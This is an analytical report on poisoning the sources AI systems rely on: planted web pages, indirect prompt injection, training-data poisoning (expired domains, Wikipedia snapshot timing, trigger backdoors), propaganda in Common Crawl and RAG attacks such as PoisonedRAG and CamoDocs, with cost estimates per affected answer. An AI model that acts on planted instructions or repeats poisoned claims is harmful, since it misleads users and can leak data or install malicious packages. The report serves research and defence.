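# Planting False Information Where AI Systems Look It Up: Cheap Attacks for Disinformation and Supply-Chain Compromise

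## How an AI system gets its information and where it can be attacked

A large language model is a program trained on a very large collection of documents to produce text. On its own, it can use only what it retained from training. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek now also search the web while preparing an answer, and coding assistants similarly look up documentation and software packages. An AI system's information substrate is the web pages, wiki entries, forum posts, documentation and registries it consults when it answers or acts. The public can write to much of this substrate. Anyone who wants an assistant to give a false answer can therefore plant false information in the sources it will consult, without altering the model.

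Many people could see false information planted in the sources that chatbots search. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* reports that 42% of US adults use chatbots to search for information. The figure comes from a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, described in *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). The 42% is a share of all adults, about half of whom don't use chatbots.

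### One question, from prompt to answer

Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, told GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, that the date was 8 August 2026 and asked whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. He was not, because Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March. Luna ran one search of PayPal's website, received 18 results, opened none of them and answered yes, citing an outdated article on the site. No attack was involved, but the episode includes every stage at which an attacker could interfere.

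The model first decides whether to search, generating either an answer or a search request. If it does not search, nothing that an attacker has just put on the web can reach the answer. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Web search tool*, says that Claude searches for information such as news, prices and facts about organisations that may have changed, and directly answers questions on topics such as settled science and basic coding. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared several models on the same 1,000 prompts. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. The developer's written instructions account for some of the gap. When given GPT-5.3-chat's search instructions, an older OpenAI model, o4-mini, searched for 478 prompts instead of 634, still more than three times as many as GPT-5.3-chat.

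Next the model writes its own search queries. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, recorded the events that ChatGPT's servers send while it answers. In their runs with the 5.3 and 5.5 Instant settings, which reply quickly, the search query never matched the user's own words, and about two thirds of the runs on Chinese questions searched only in English.

| ChatGPT setting | Search queries | Main candidate pages | Cited pages |
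|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2 Instant | 2.36 | 39.38 | 5.91 |
| 5.3 Instant | 1.06 | 18.74 | 5.55 |
| 5.4 Thinking | 11.82 | 73.51 | 7.81 |
| 5.5 Instant | 1.45 | 23.47 | 6.53 |

(The 5.2 and 5.4 settings answered smaller sets of questions than the other two, so the rows are only roughly comparable.)

A search mostly returns a list of titles, addresses and snippets, which are short extracts from each result. The model may then open a page or search within it, as OpenAI's developer guide explains, or it may answer straight from the snippets. Luna answered from the snippets alone in 53.6% of its search episodes. This seems to depend on the set-up at least as much as on the model, because Luna did so in only 9.9% of episodes when Walters and colleagues gave it a fixed list of ten results. Across the seven model configurations they tested with that list, answers from snippets alone were out of date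 6.4% of the time, against 1.3% for answers that cited a page the model had opened. A couple of lines can therefore be enough for an attack if they happen to appear in the snippet.

Finally, the model selects among the results and composes the answer. Its citations show only part of that selection. Amani and colleagues split answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok into individual claims and found that between 14% and 53% of the claims were supported by pages that the search returned but the answer didn't cite. A planted page can therefore shape an answer without being cited. OpenAI gives developers a list of the pages consulted, which is often longer than the list of citations.

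### What the model already knew

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, using data that ends at a cutoff date. In the PayPal case, the old name could have come from Luna's training, the outdated article or both, and it is impossible to tell which from the answer alone.

Ordinary answers also mix trained knowledge with retrieved text. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) collected daily answers to commercial questions for 90 days, then replayed the questions to see what each engine retrieved. ChatGPT (here GPT-5.4 nano) cited only pages that its own search had returned, but 46% of its brand mentions had no supporting page and came from what the model had learned in training.

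An attacker can target either source. In a training-time attack, someone plants text so that a model learns from it and stores the effect in its weights. This attack does nothing until a developer collects the text and trains on it, but it can then affect answers for which the model never searches, and deleting the original page does not undo it. In a retrieval-time attack, someone plants text so that a system finds and reads it while answering, which leaves the model unchanged. This attack can begin to work once a search engine has indexed the page, but only on questions whose searches return it. LLM grooming, the publishing of propaganda in bulk so that language models absorb or retrieve it, covers both routes, which is one reason people who disagree about whether grooming "works" are so often discussing different attacks.

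Models do not always accept retrieved text that contradicts what they learned in training. Walters and colleagues tested open models on 50 outdated claims about footballers and other sports figures. When gemma-4-31b had to find the right page in a list of results, it endorsed 14 of the 50 claims, but it endorsed none when the page was placed directly in its prompt. The much smaller qwen3-8b endorsed 16 of 49 claims when it had to find the page and still endorsed 8 of 49 when the page was in its prompt. Models probably also resist planted claims that contradict something well known, but they have no prior knowledge that would lead them to reject a claim about something absent from their training data.

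### Who can write to the sources

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means fetching documents that match a question and giving them to the model to use in its answer. The simplest form searches a fixed document store, such as a company's manuals. Software converts each passage and the question into embeddings, lists of numbers that roughly capture their meaning, and gives the model the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. Normally only the store's maintainers can add to it, unless it takes in outside material such as customers' emails. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) point out in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* that experiments on poisoning these stores, including PoisonedRAG, generally assume the attacker can already write to them, which is often unrealistic when the store is private or curated.

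Live web search removes that barrier. Anyone can put up a website, and anyone with an account can usually post or edit text on sites that carry user-generated content (UGC), such as Reddit or Wikipedia. The search engine behind each assistant still determines which of those pages can reach it. In the conversations that users donated to Amani and colleagues, Reddit and YouTube dominated the results that ChatGPT and Grok received, while Claude's results contained neither. Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media and shopping platform, was prominent in DeepSeek's results and absent from the others. So a Reddit comment that reaches one assistant may never reach another. Developers who build on these models can restrict the sources further. OpenAI, for example, lets them limit a search to as many as 100 domains, or block as many.

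A deep-research agent is an AI system that splits a question into many searches and writes a cited report from the results. Microsoft describes a mode that may open and read many pages and run for several minutes. Each round of searching can build on the one before. Jiang and colleagues observed this pattern in ChatGPT's 5.4 Thinking setting, although it is not a full deep-research product. It named a particular website to search in 25.1% of its first-round queries and 54.7% of later ones. Anyone who can publish on the web can add to the sources a deep-research agent searches. Running dozens of searches does not necessarily dilute the influence of a single planted page, because Zhang and colleagues found that the searches often converge on the same few pages of user-generated content.

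Coding assistants also read text written by people who publish software. The software supply chain consists of the outside packages, tools and documentation that a program and its developers depend on. Large public package registries accept uploads from almost anyone who registers, and a package's author usually writes its description.

### The attacker's chain

A retrieval-time attack needs four things to happen in order: someone publishes the text, a search returns it, the model repeats it, and the text stays in place long enough to matter.

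*Publishing* is the easy part. The attacker can post on an existing site or set up a seeded domain, a website made to place chosen claims where search engines, crawlers and AI systems will find them. Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means shaping web content so that AI systems retrieve, cite or repeat it, and many legitimate businesses do it on their own pages.

*Retrieval* is much less certain. Jiang and colleagues asked ChatGPT the same questions 20 times each. Of the candidate pages, 40.8% with 5.3 Instant and 44.5% with 5.5 Instant appeared in only one run, and fewer than one in ten appeared in 14 or more. Pages that appeared in more runs were also more likely to be cited. Chen and Koudas found that retrieval explained 32% of the variation in ChatGPT's citations between pages of the same website, compared with 2.8% for page properties such as length or headings. Both results are correlations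 from questions on which many pages compete. An attacker has better odds in a data void, where so few reliable pages cover a topic that unreliable ones fill the search results, as often happens when news first breaks.

*Repetition* has its own measure. Uptake is the share of answers that repeat a planted claim, among those for which the planted text was retrieved. Zhang and colleagues write E for the event that the altered page reaches the agent and M for the event that the report mentions the attacker's chosen name. They saw no mention without exposure, so

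$$\Pr[M] = \Pr[E] \times \Pr[M \mid E]$$

and the last factor is the uptake. Suppose a planted page reaches the model in 20% of answers and uptake is 50%. Then 10% of all answers repeat the claim. An experimenter who inserts the page by hand has set the first factor to 1 and will report 50%. Both numbers are correct, but only the lower one describes what users would meet.

*Staying in place* depends on moderators, who may delete a post, and on the search engine, which may stop returning it. Chen and Koudas compared citations across two-week windows. Within one window, 63–67% of the variation between pages of a website was repeatable. Windows ten weeks apart shared only 14% of it for ChatGPT, 29% for Gemini and none for Perplexity. A page that is cited often in July can therefore be cited much less by September even if no one removes it, so an attacker who wants a lasting effect will probably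 have to keep publishing. Deleting a page may not take effect immediately, because a search tool may serve stored copies. OpenAI's search tool has a setting that uses only stored copies.

### False evidence, hidden instructions and invention

The same wrong sentence in an answer can have quite different causes, and people often file all of them under "the AI was manipulated".

False evidence is a false claim on a page that the model uses as a source. It need not be malicious. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, once recommended putting glue in pizza sauce based on an 11-year-old Reddit joke. Such text doesn't address the model and has the same form as a true statement, so it is hard to filter.

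In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places an instruction to the model inside a page, email or file that the model will read, often hiding it from human readers. This can succeed because the user's request and the retrieved page both reach the model as text, and the model may act on a command in the page as though the user had given it. Besides making a wrong statement, an agent with access to tools might send out private data or run a program. Developers can train a model to ignore commands in web pages, but that training does little against a page that merely claims a product is excellent, because the model searches in order to use what pages claim.

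AI systems can invent information without an attacker or a web page to mislead them, which the field usually calls hallucination. Amani and colleagues could not trace 15–20% or more of the claims in search-based answers to anything the search had returned. For ChatGPT, judge models rated the factual accuracy of these claims at 2.84 out of 5, compared with 3.47 for claims that the adjacent citation supported. Invented web addresses made up only 1–2% of citations.

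To tell these apart, an investigator needs the record of everything the system retrieved. Citations alone can mislead, because the system may leave out the page that caused the false answer and cite one that did not. Walters and colleagues found that 2.6% of Luna's graded answers were contradicted by the page they cited. An audit that counts every false answer as a successful planting will overstate how often attackers succeed.

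### Who attacks, and for what

States want their account of events to appear in answers to many questions, over months or years, without seeming to come from them. Miller (2026), in *AI Manipulation*, reports that material from a sanctioned Russian influence operation surfaced favourably in five leading AI models. The Cipher Brief's *AI Summaries Are Susceptible to Manipulation*, an opinion article, cites a Moscow firm's leaked plans for Wikipedia-style reference sites and fake think tanks that would shape what search engines and AI systems treat as reliable.

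Marketers want chatbots to name their product, preferably near the top of a list. For a Chinese state television investigation, researchers flooded the web with fake reviews of the Apollo-9, a fitness tracker that did not exist. According to The Cipher Brief, chatbots were recommending the tracker within hours, and some still did a day after the programme exposed the trick.

Fraudsters want money or personal details, so they need far less reach than a government does. One answer that sends one person to a false customer-service number may pay for the whole effort. Software attackers want a developer, or a coding agent working for one, to install a malicious package or follow a false instruction in documentation. If the agent installs the package itself, the attack can succeed without anyone reading the planted text.

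## What it costs to plant text in training data and in retrieved pages

False text costs almost nothing to produce. For a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study of medical misinformation, Alber and colleagues generated 2,000 malicious articles for US$5.00, or a quarter of a cent each, according to a passage quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. An attacker could add the same articles to a training set or put them on a website for chatbots to find, so writing them costs the same either way. The main expense is getting the text to a model and keeping it there.

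In the medical study, Alber and colleagues replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens (the word fragments that models process), or 0.001% of the data, with vaccine misinformation, and harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8%. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, an article on medical uses of language models, adds that the prompts were adversarial and that the poisoned model's scores on standard language benchmarks did not change, so a developer who relied on those benchmarks would not have noticed the poisoning. The researchers put the articles into the training data themselves, so the $5 paid only for the text, not for getting it into anyone else's training set.

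### Getting text into a training set

Many large image datasets are just lists of web addresses with captions. People training a model download the pictures from those addresses, sometimes when the list is years old. By then some of the domain names have expired, and anyone can buy them and serve different pictures. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, call this split-view poisoning, because the compiler and the later user see different content at the same address.

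At 2023 prices, an attacker could have spent $60 a year on expired domains and controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two widely used collections of captioned pictures. Older datasets were easier to poison because more of their domains had expired, but new ones were vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to assemble, so on the day it came out, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that together cost less than $1,000.

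To find out whether anyone still downloaded these lists, the team bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets, logged the requests and returned only error messages. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also looked for signs that somebody had already tried this attack and found none.

The researchers then simulated an attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. For each target, they swapped 1,000 images, 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained an image-recognition model on the result. The model gave the target picture the attacker's chosen label in 60% of cases. Attacks meant to make a filter for sexual images flag a harmless picture worked about 90% of the time. These results are for image models, so they are weak evidence of how many pages it takes to teach a language model a false statement.

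Carlini and colleagues' other attack does target text. Wikipedia discourages developers from crawling its live site and instead publishes regular snapshots, which many training sets use. Editors undo most vandalism quickly, but an edit that is live when the snapshot copies the article stays in that snapshot even after editors revert it. The team estimated that an attacker who timed edits well could get malicious text into 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles in a snapshot. The estimates for other language editions ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

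The estimate is based on 18 months of edit history, and nobody made any edits to test it. In that history, about 32% of reversions came more than an hour after the edit. Carlini and colleagues expect that account bans and limits on editing would stop anyone from reaching such totals, but an attacker interested in one obscure article doesn't need to reach them.

Both attacks can be made harder. After the team warned the datasets' maintainers, six of the ten began publishing a digital fingerprint of each image, so that a downloader can reject a file that has changed. This check also rejects images that websites have resized or recompressed for innocent reasons. Of 3.3 million images in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original fingerprints. Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply editors' corrections before releasing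 it. By the team's estimate, editors undo about half of all vandalism within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the delay would cut the amount that ends up in the snapshot by a factor of five.

### What 250 documents did, and did not, teach a model

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stayed about the same as model size increased in the models they tested. Earlier experiments had assumed that an attacker controls some percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would make bigger models harder to poison because they train on more text. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They scattered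 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data.

The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents amounted to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of all training tokens. Planting 0.1% would have required 260 million tokens, roughly 600 times as many.

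Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by random text. The trained models wrote normally until the phrase appeared in a prompt, and then they produced gibberish. The team measured this with perplexity, a score that rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 means visibly degraded text, and the poisoned models' scores rose by more than 200.

The models learned that one string of characters tends to come before random text, which is not a false belief because gibberish asserts nothing. An ordinary user who never typed the string would see no effect. The task was also unusually easy in one respect, because an arbitrary trigger phrase probably occurs almost nowhere in the clean data, so nothing there contradicts the association. A false claim about a well-reported war has to compete with many accurate pages. The figure of 250 therefore can't be applied to propaganda,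 though people often quote it that way.

Souly and colleagues also tested other behaviours, all of which needed a trigger. They taught Pythia, an older open model with 6.9 billion parameters, to switch from English to German. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo, training the finished models further on a small set of examples, to comply with harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the training data, even when the number of clean examples grew from 1,000 to 100,000.

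It is less clear whether such effects survive a developer's later training. Souly and colleagues kept training the poisoned Pythia models on clean data, and the language switch slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. They did not test post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a helpful assistant, and they describe earlier evidence on it as inconclusive.

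In its account of the experiment, Anthropic says attackers' main difficulty is guaranteeing that a developer will train on their text. An attacker who could guarantee this for a single page could simply make that page longer. Needing less poisoned text does not help an attacker get it into the training data.

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, tested a case closer to disinformation. They continued training eight open models, without a trigger, on false statements such as the claim that Berlin is the capital of France. After 1,000 statements about each target, the models rated the false capital above the true one in 95.8% to 100% of direct comparisons.

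A model can recite a planted claim almost every time and still rarely act on it. Tian and Rizoiu had each model answer yes-or-no questions about groups of cities, then used a fixed rule to turn the answers into a choice of capital. The rule picked the planted capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did for a model trained on the same number of true statements.

Tian and Rizoiu's second test used real misinformation. During Australia's bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. Police had taken legal action against 183 people over fire-related matters of all kinds, and had charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained a Qwen3.5 model on the posts and asked it for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires, mostly with prompts that didn't mention arson. Claims of arson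 arrests appeared in 15 of its 36 answers, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text and 3 of 36 after training on corrected versions of the posts.

This is good evidence that a model can learn a false story from its training data and repeat it without being asked about it. But an attacker couldn't work out from it how much to publish. The posts made up 1.76% of the text in that round of training, about 11,000 times the share that the 250 documents had in the training data of Souly and colleagues' largest model. The results also varied between repetitions, from 2 to 8 false answers out of 12.

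### Propaganda in a public web archive

These researchers all controlled the training data. A propagandist needs a crawler to collect the page and a developer to keep it. *Pravda in the pipeline*, an April 2026 audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), examined how far real propaganda had got through these steps. The lab searched Common Crawl, a public web archive that adds roughly 2 billion items a month. Many developers train on it, especially outside the largest companies.

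In November 2024 the archive held 37 pages from the English-language site of the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that publish in bulk. A year later it held about 40,000. DFRLab attributes the growth partly to the complete directory of pages that the site provides to crawlers.

Even if all 40,000 Pravda pages had landed in a single monthly release, they would have made up only about 0.002% of it. Alber and colleagues saw an effect with half that share, but their articles went straight into the training data, while the Pravda pages still have to get through each developer's filters. DFRLab predicts that the pages will "almost certainly" skew future models on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. The lab couldn't test this prediction because it needed a large model that had not yet been turned into a chatbot, and the one it used, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, had a training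 cutoff of December 2023, before the network published most of its articles.

DFRLab therefore tested older material. It gave the model the opening sentence of an article and checked whether it continued with the original text. The clearest match was a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times during 2023, and Llama reproduced it almost word for word.

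A model can hardly recite an article from its first line if it has never seen the article. The test shows memorisation, but a model that passes it may still call the story false when a user asks about it, and DFRLab did not report testing this. Llama may also have learned from copies other than the 17 archived pages, because RT is a large outlet and other websites may have copied the article.

Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian operation, published a lot with much less apparent effect. Common Crawl archived nearly 10,000 pages from one of its sites during 2023, but DFRLab could not get Llama to reproduce any of that site's content. Meta filters web pages for quality and removes duplicates before training, which could explain the result. Alternatively, Llama may have trained on the pages, but each one may have appeared too rarely for it to memorise. The test can't distinguish these explanations.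 A model might also pick up a general slant from thousands of articles without being able to reproduce any of them.

A third operation, which Google calls Glassbridge, failed because of how it built its websites. It is a network of Chinese public-relations firms that spread state media under other labels. Many of its pages load their text with JavaScript, which runs in the reader's browser. Common Crawl's software doesn't run JavaScript, so it saved those pages without their text. Press releases on Glassbridge domains did not have this problem, and Llama could reproduce one from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN nearly verbatim. It could also reproduce phone numbers and web addresses from other companies' announcements. Again, the model may have learned these from copies elsewhere, since firms send out press releases so that many sites will carry them.

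DFRLab concludes that success varies greatly, often by chance. In its cases, one article became part of a leading open model, while thousands of pages from another operation left no trace that the lab could find. Someone who spends a few hundred dollars trying to influence a model's training is therefore relying largely on luck.

### How the two routes differ

Text planted in retrieved pages takes effect much sooner than text planted in training data. Chatbots were recommending the fictitious Apollo-9 tracker within hours. A page written for training has no effect until a crawler collects it, a developer adds it to a dataset, and a model trained on that dataset is released. This can take years, and in April 2026 Llama 3.1 405B Base still contained nothing published after 2023. An attacker who wants to affect an election next week therefore has to rely on retrieval.

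An attacker who targets retrieval can also see whether the effort is working. Anyone can ask a chatbot the target question, look at the sources it cites, rewrite the page and try again the next day. An attacker who targets training data can search Common Crawl, as DFRLab did, to learn whether the archive holds a page, but companies usually don't disclose which pages they kept for training. If the finished model does repeat the claim, the attacker can't easily tell which page caused it, and by then it is too late to change the wording.

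A developer selects training data once, before training, so a page rejected at that stage reaches nobody through that model. An AI system that searches the web selects pages again for each question. In Jiang and colleagues' repeated runs, most pages were often left out, but a page that is left out of most conversations can still reach some users.

An attacker who plants text in retrieved pages can target one question in one language on one assistant. Text planted in training data goes to everyone who trains on the archive, and the attacker can't choose who they are. However, it also affects answers that the model gives without searching, so it reaches users whom retrieval misses.

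The same planted text can also work through both training data and retrieved pages. Suppose someone adds a false sentence to a Wikipedia article shortly before a snapshot is taken, and an editor removes it an hour later. The retrieval attack has failed because hardly any chatbot users will have seen the sentence. But the snapshot still contains it, and a developer may train a model on that snapshot months later. Quick moderation protects people who search the live site much better than it protects people who later use that model.

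### The cost of an affected answer

A simple calculation shows which of these differences matters most for cost. The inputs are invented for illustration. Let *N* be the number of relevant questions that people ask an AI system each month. On the retrieval route, *r* is the chance that the planted text is retrieved for a question, *u* is uptake, and *T* is the number of months for which the text stays in place. On the training route, *s* is the chance that the text survives filtering and the model learns it, *v* is the chance that the model then repeats the claim in an answer, and *L* is the number of months for which people use the model. The expected numbers of affected answers are

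$$A_{\text{retrieval}} = N \cdot r \cdot u \cdot T \qquad\text{and}\qquad A_{\text{training}} = N \cdot s \cdot v \cdot L.$$

If users ask 10,000 questions a month, with *r* = 0.6 and *u* = 0.4, then 2,400 answers a month repeat the claim. If the attacker spent $500 and the page stayed up for a month, each of those answers cost about $0.21. If a moderator removed the page after three days, only 240 answers would repeat the claim, at a cost of about $2.08 each.

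Now suppose that the attacker had spent the same $500 on training data and that the model stayed in use for 12 months. Training yields 120,000 × *s* × *v* affected answers. The two routes break even when

$$s \cdot v = \frac{r \cdot u \cdot T}{L},$$

and retrieval wins only when *s*·*v* is smaller than that. The threshold is 0.02 for a page that lasts a month and 0.002 for one that lasts three days.

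| Time in place | Affected answers | Cost of each | Retrieval wins if *s*·*v* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 28,800 | $0.02 | 0.24 |
| 1 month | 2,400 | $0.21 | 0.02 |
| 3 days | 240 | $2.08 | 0.002 |
| 2.5 hours | about 8 | $60 | 0.00007 |

The last row uses the average time English Wikipedia took to detect vandalism in Carlini and colleagues' data. This may overstate how long search tools can retrieve the planted text, since an editor may remove it before a search engine indexes it. But some search tools serve stored copies, which would keep a deleted sentence available for longer.

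The cost of an affected answer rises about 3,500-fold from the top row to the bottom one, and only the removal time differs between them. Retrieval (*r*) and uptake (*u*) cannot exceed 1, so raising both to that maximum would improve the attacker's result only about fourfold. Both can be very low, and a page that no search returns affects no answers however long it stays up. But once a page is retrieved at a reasonable rate, the cost per affected answer depends mostly on how long the page survives, so any claim that retrieval-time attacks are cheap should give a removal time.

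The chance of retrieval depends partly on whether the assistant searches. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 14% of questions in Amani and colleagues' comparison. At that rate, if the planted page turned up in 60% of searches, *r* would be 0.084 instead of 0.6. A month in place would then yield 336 affected answers at about $1.49 each, and the break-even value of *s*·*v* would fall from 0.02 to 0.0028. Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched for 82.5% of the same prompts, so an affected answer would cost about $0.25. An assistant that seldom searches is a poor target for planted pages, although questions about recent events probably prompt more searching than the mixed set in that comparison.

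The product *s*·*v* is much harder to estimate. In the bushfire experiment, the trained model repeated the false story in 15 of 36 answers, which suggests a *v* of about 0.4 for a model that has thoroughly learned a claim. At that value, training would match a month of retrieval if the text had a 1-in-20 chance of surviving and being learned, and three days of retrieval if the chance were 1 in 200. Nobody has measured that chance for a few hundred ordinary web pages. DFRLab's cases include one article that evidently survived and was learned, and thousands of pages that apparently were not, but the lab chose its cases by hand, so they can't be used to estimate a success rate. With so little known about *s*, neither route can be called cheaper in general.

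Other assumptions favour one route or the other. The calculation counts a single trained model, although many developers use Common Crawl and several models could learn the same text. It also treats an affected answer next year as equal to one tomorrow, although a fraudster or election campaign would value the earlier one more. The $500 is a single payment, but an attacker whose pages keep disappearing can put up new ones, probably for less than the first batch. Removal therefore makes an attack expensive only if republishing is harder than deleting. If each replacement cost $50 and lasted three days, for example, the cost for that batch would fall to about $0.21 per affected answer again.

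### Blocking a page and retraining a model

DFRLab considers the training route more serious because it is so hard to undo. When a developer learns that a website carries propaganda, it can stop its assistant from retrieving anything from that domain, which ends the retrieval-time attack through that site for all users at once. The developer can't block a claim in the model's weights this way. The lab argues that the only fix is to retrain the whole model, which is extremely expensive.

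DFRLab supports this with the 250-document experiment, which it describes as compromising the answers of very large and highly capable models. That overstates the result. The models produced gibberish after a trigger, and the largest had about 3% as many parameters as the Llama model that DFRLab tested. But the argument about reversal doesn't depend on the experiment, because deleting a source doesn't undo its effect on a trained model's weights, however many documents it took to change them.

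Developers can try to repair a poisoned model without retraining it from scratch, but the evidence that this works is mixed. Further clean training weakened the language switch in Souly and colleagues' Pythia models but did not reliably remove it. When Tian and Rizoiu trained poisoned models on true statements, the models gave the correct fact again, but the decisions that depended on it did not recover.

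Repairs to a poisoned model are difficult to check. When Tian and Rizoiu directly compared the true and planted capitals, some of the poisoned models preferred the true one for certain countries even before any correction. Yet in the smallest model, those countries accounted for 26 of the 63 decisions that had flipped from the true capital to the planted one. A developer who tests a model by asking it for the capital may therefore conclude that the false claim is gone when it still affects the model's other output.

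Another option is to check the model's output without changing the model. In the medical study, Alber and colleagues compared the output with a database of established biomedical relationships, and *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that this caught 91.9% of the harmful responses. No comparable database exists for most disputed political claims, especially those about recent events.

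Blocking a domain has limits too. Somebody first has to notice the site, and its owner can move to a new address. When the false text is a comment on Reddit or a sentence on Wikipedia, a developer can't block the domain without losing everything else on it. In the calculation, a block sets *T* for one site, and *T* is smaller the sooner someone identifies that site.

Developers replace their models often, so 12 months may be too high an estimate for *L*, but the effect may outlast *L* because a successor trained on the same archive can learn the same claim again. Blocking Pravda's domains in a chatbot's search tool does not remove the 40,000 pages already in Common Crawl. DFRLab recommends that developers audit such archives and filter out known propaganda before training. It considers this most urgent for smaller companies and for developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can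 download, because they rely more on public data and are less likely to screen it rigorously.

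## How planted pages get retrieved

The cost calculation used an invented figure for *r*, the chance that a search returns the planted text. Attackers control this chance less than any other part of a retrieval-time attack. They can write whatever they like and pay to keep it online, but an assistant receives the page only if a search engine ranks it above other people's pages on the subject. Many laboratory studies report high success rates for planted text partly because the researchers made retrieval easy or skipped it.

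### PoisonedRAG

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, planted false passages in the document stores of question-answering systems. Their attacker chooses a question and a wrong answer, then adds a few passages to the store. The attacker can't read the store or query the model. In the harder, black-box version of the test, the attacker also has no access to the software that finds passages.

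That software scores each passage *T* by its similarity to the question *Q*:

$$\text{score}(Q,T) = \text{Sim}\big(f_Q(Q),\, f_T(T)\big)$$

Here $f_Q$ and $f_T$ produce the embeddings, and Sim measures how close they are. The model receives the *k* highest-scoring passages (five in the main tests).

A planted passage has to meet two conditions. The retrieval condition is that it scores high enough to be among the top *k* passages retrieved. The generation condition is that the model gives the attacker's answer when that passage is its only context. Zou and colleagues reason that a passage that misleads the model by itself is also more likely to mislead it alongside others.

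These conditions can conflict. The text most similar to a question is the question itself, but repeating the question supplies no false answer. Zou and colleagues therefore joined two pieces of text. One is a false statement of about 30 words. A language model wrote it and, if necessary, rewrote it until the statement produced the wrong answer in a trial run. This took fewer than three attempts on average. The other piece makes the passage resemble the question, and in the black-box version it is a copy of the question.

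With five such passages per question in a store of 2,681,468 passages, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 each gave the attacker's answer to 97% of 100 test questions. The researchers counted any reply containing the wrong answer as a success. When they checked GPT-4's replies by hand, its figure fell to 92%. Newer models have since replaced both.

The model receives only five passages however large the store is, and the attacker planted exactly five. On average, 96% of the passages that reached the model were planted. The 97% therefore reflects how a model answers when nearly all its evidence supports the same false claim.

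Zou and colleagues also planted each piece of text on its own. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the share of retrieved passages that were planted, and the second is the share of questions to which PaLM 2 gave the attacker's answer.

| Planted text | Natural Questions (2.7 million passages) | HotpotQA (5.2 million) | MS-MARCO (8.8 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 100%, 3% | 100%, 6% | 100%, 2% |
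| False statement only | 48%, 69% | 99%, 100% | 36%, 57% |
| Both | 96%, 97% | 100%, 99% | 89%, 91% |

Copying the question made a large difference on two of the three question sets. On the third, HotpotQA, false statements reached the model even without the copied question, perhaps because HotpotQA questions tend to be long and name things that any false answer would also mention.

Zou and colleagues assume that the attacker can write to the store. For stores built from Wikipedia, they rely on Carlini and colleagues' estimate of how many articles an attacker could alter. But a Wikipedia editor would probably delete a paragraph that began by repeating someone's question.

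They also assume that the attacker knows the question word for word. On the live web, an assistant usually writes its own search query, which may not match the user's wording. Web search engines also use signals other than similarity to rank pages, so copying a likely question does not guarantee a place in the results. Even if an attacker gets one page into the results, it will usually appear alongside many pages by other people.

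### Later attacks on document stores

Later researchers have dropped some of these assumptions. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced CorruptRAG, which uses one planted text per question instead of five.

*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also limits the attacker to one document per question. The document presents the false answer as news. It states that the old answer used to be correct, then describes invented events that supposedly changed it. Four small open models from the Llama and Qwen families gave the attacker's answer to between 61% and 91% of questions.

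This is weak evidence about retrieval because the stores were small. For Natural Questions, Lu and colleagues kept only 115 to 127 genuine passages out of 2.7 million. They tested 100 questions with one planted document each, so nearly half the store was false. The largest store held 9,139 genuine passages and had the lowest success rate, at 61% to 63%. Its questions were also different, so the size of the store may not explain the lower rate.

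Earlier attacks copied the user's question into the planted text, which made them easy to catch. In *CamoDocs*, Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) filtered out retrieved passages that closely repeated the question, and every earlier attack they tested then succeeded less than 12% of the time. Their own attack leaves out the copied question. It mixes false text with ordinary text on the same subject and changes some words so that the retrieval software scores the planted documents as less similar to each other. On HotpotQA, averaged over the defences they tested, it succeeded 61.8% of the time against GPT-5.4-mini and 55.1% against Claude Haiku 4.5.

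So planted text can work on recent models without repeating the question. But Jung and colleagues still chose the questions in advance and gave their attacker write access, to study poisoning "in isolation". They planted ten documents per question, which often made up at least half of what the model received. An attacker on the open web can rarely count on supplying such a large share.

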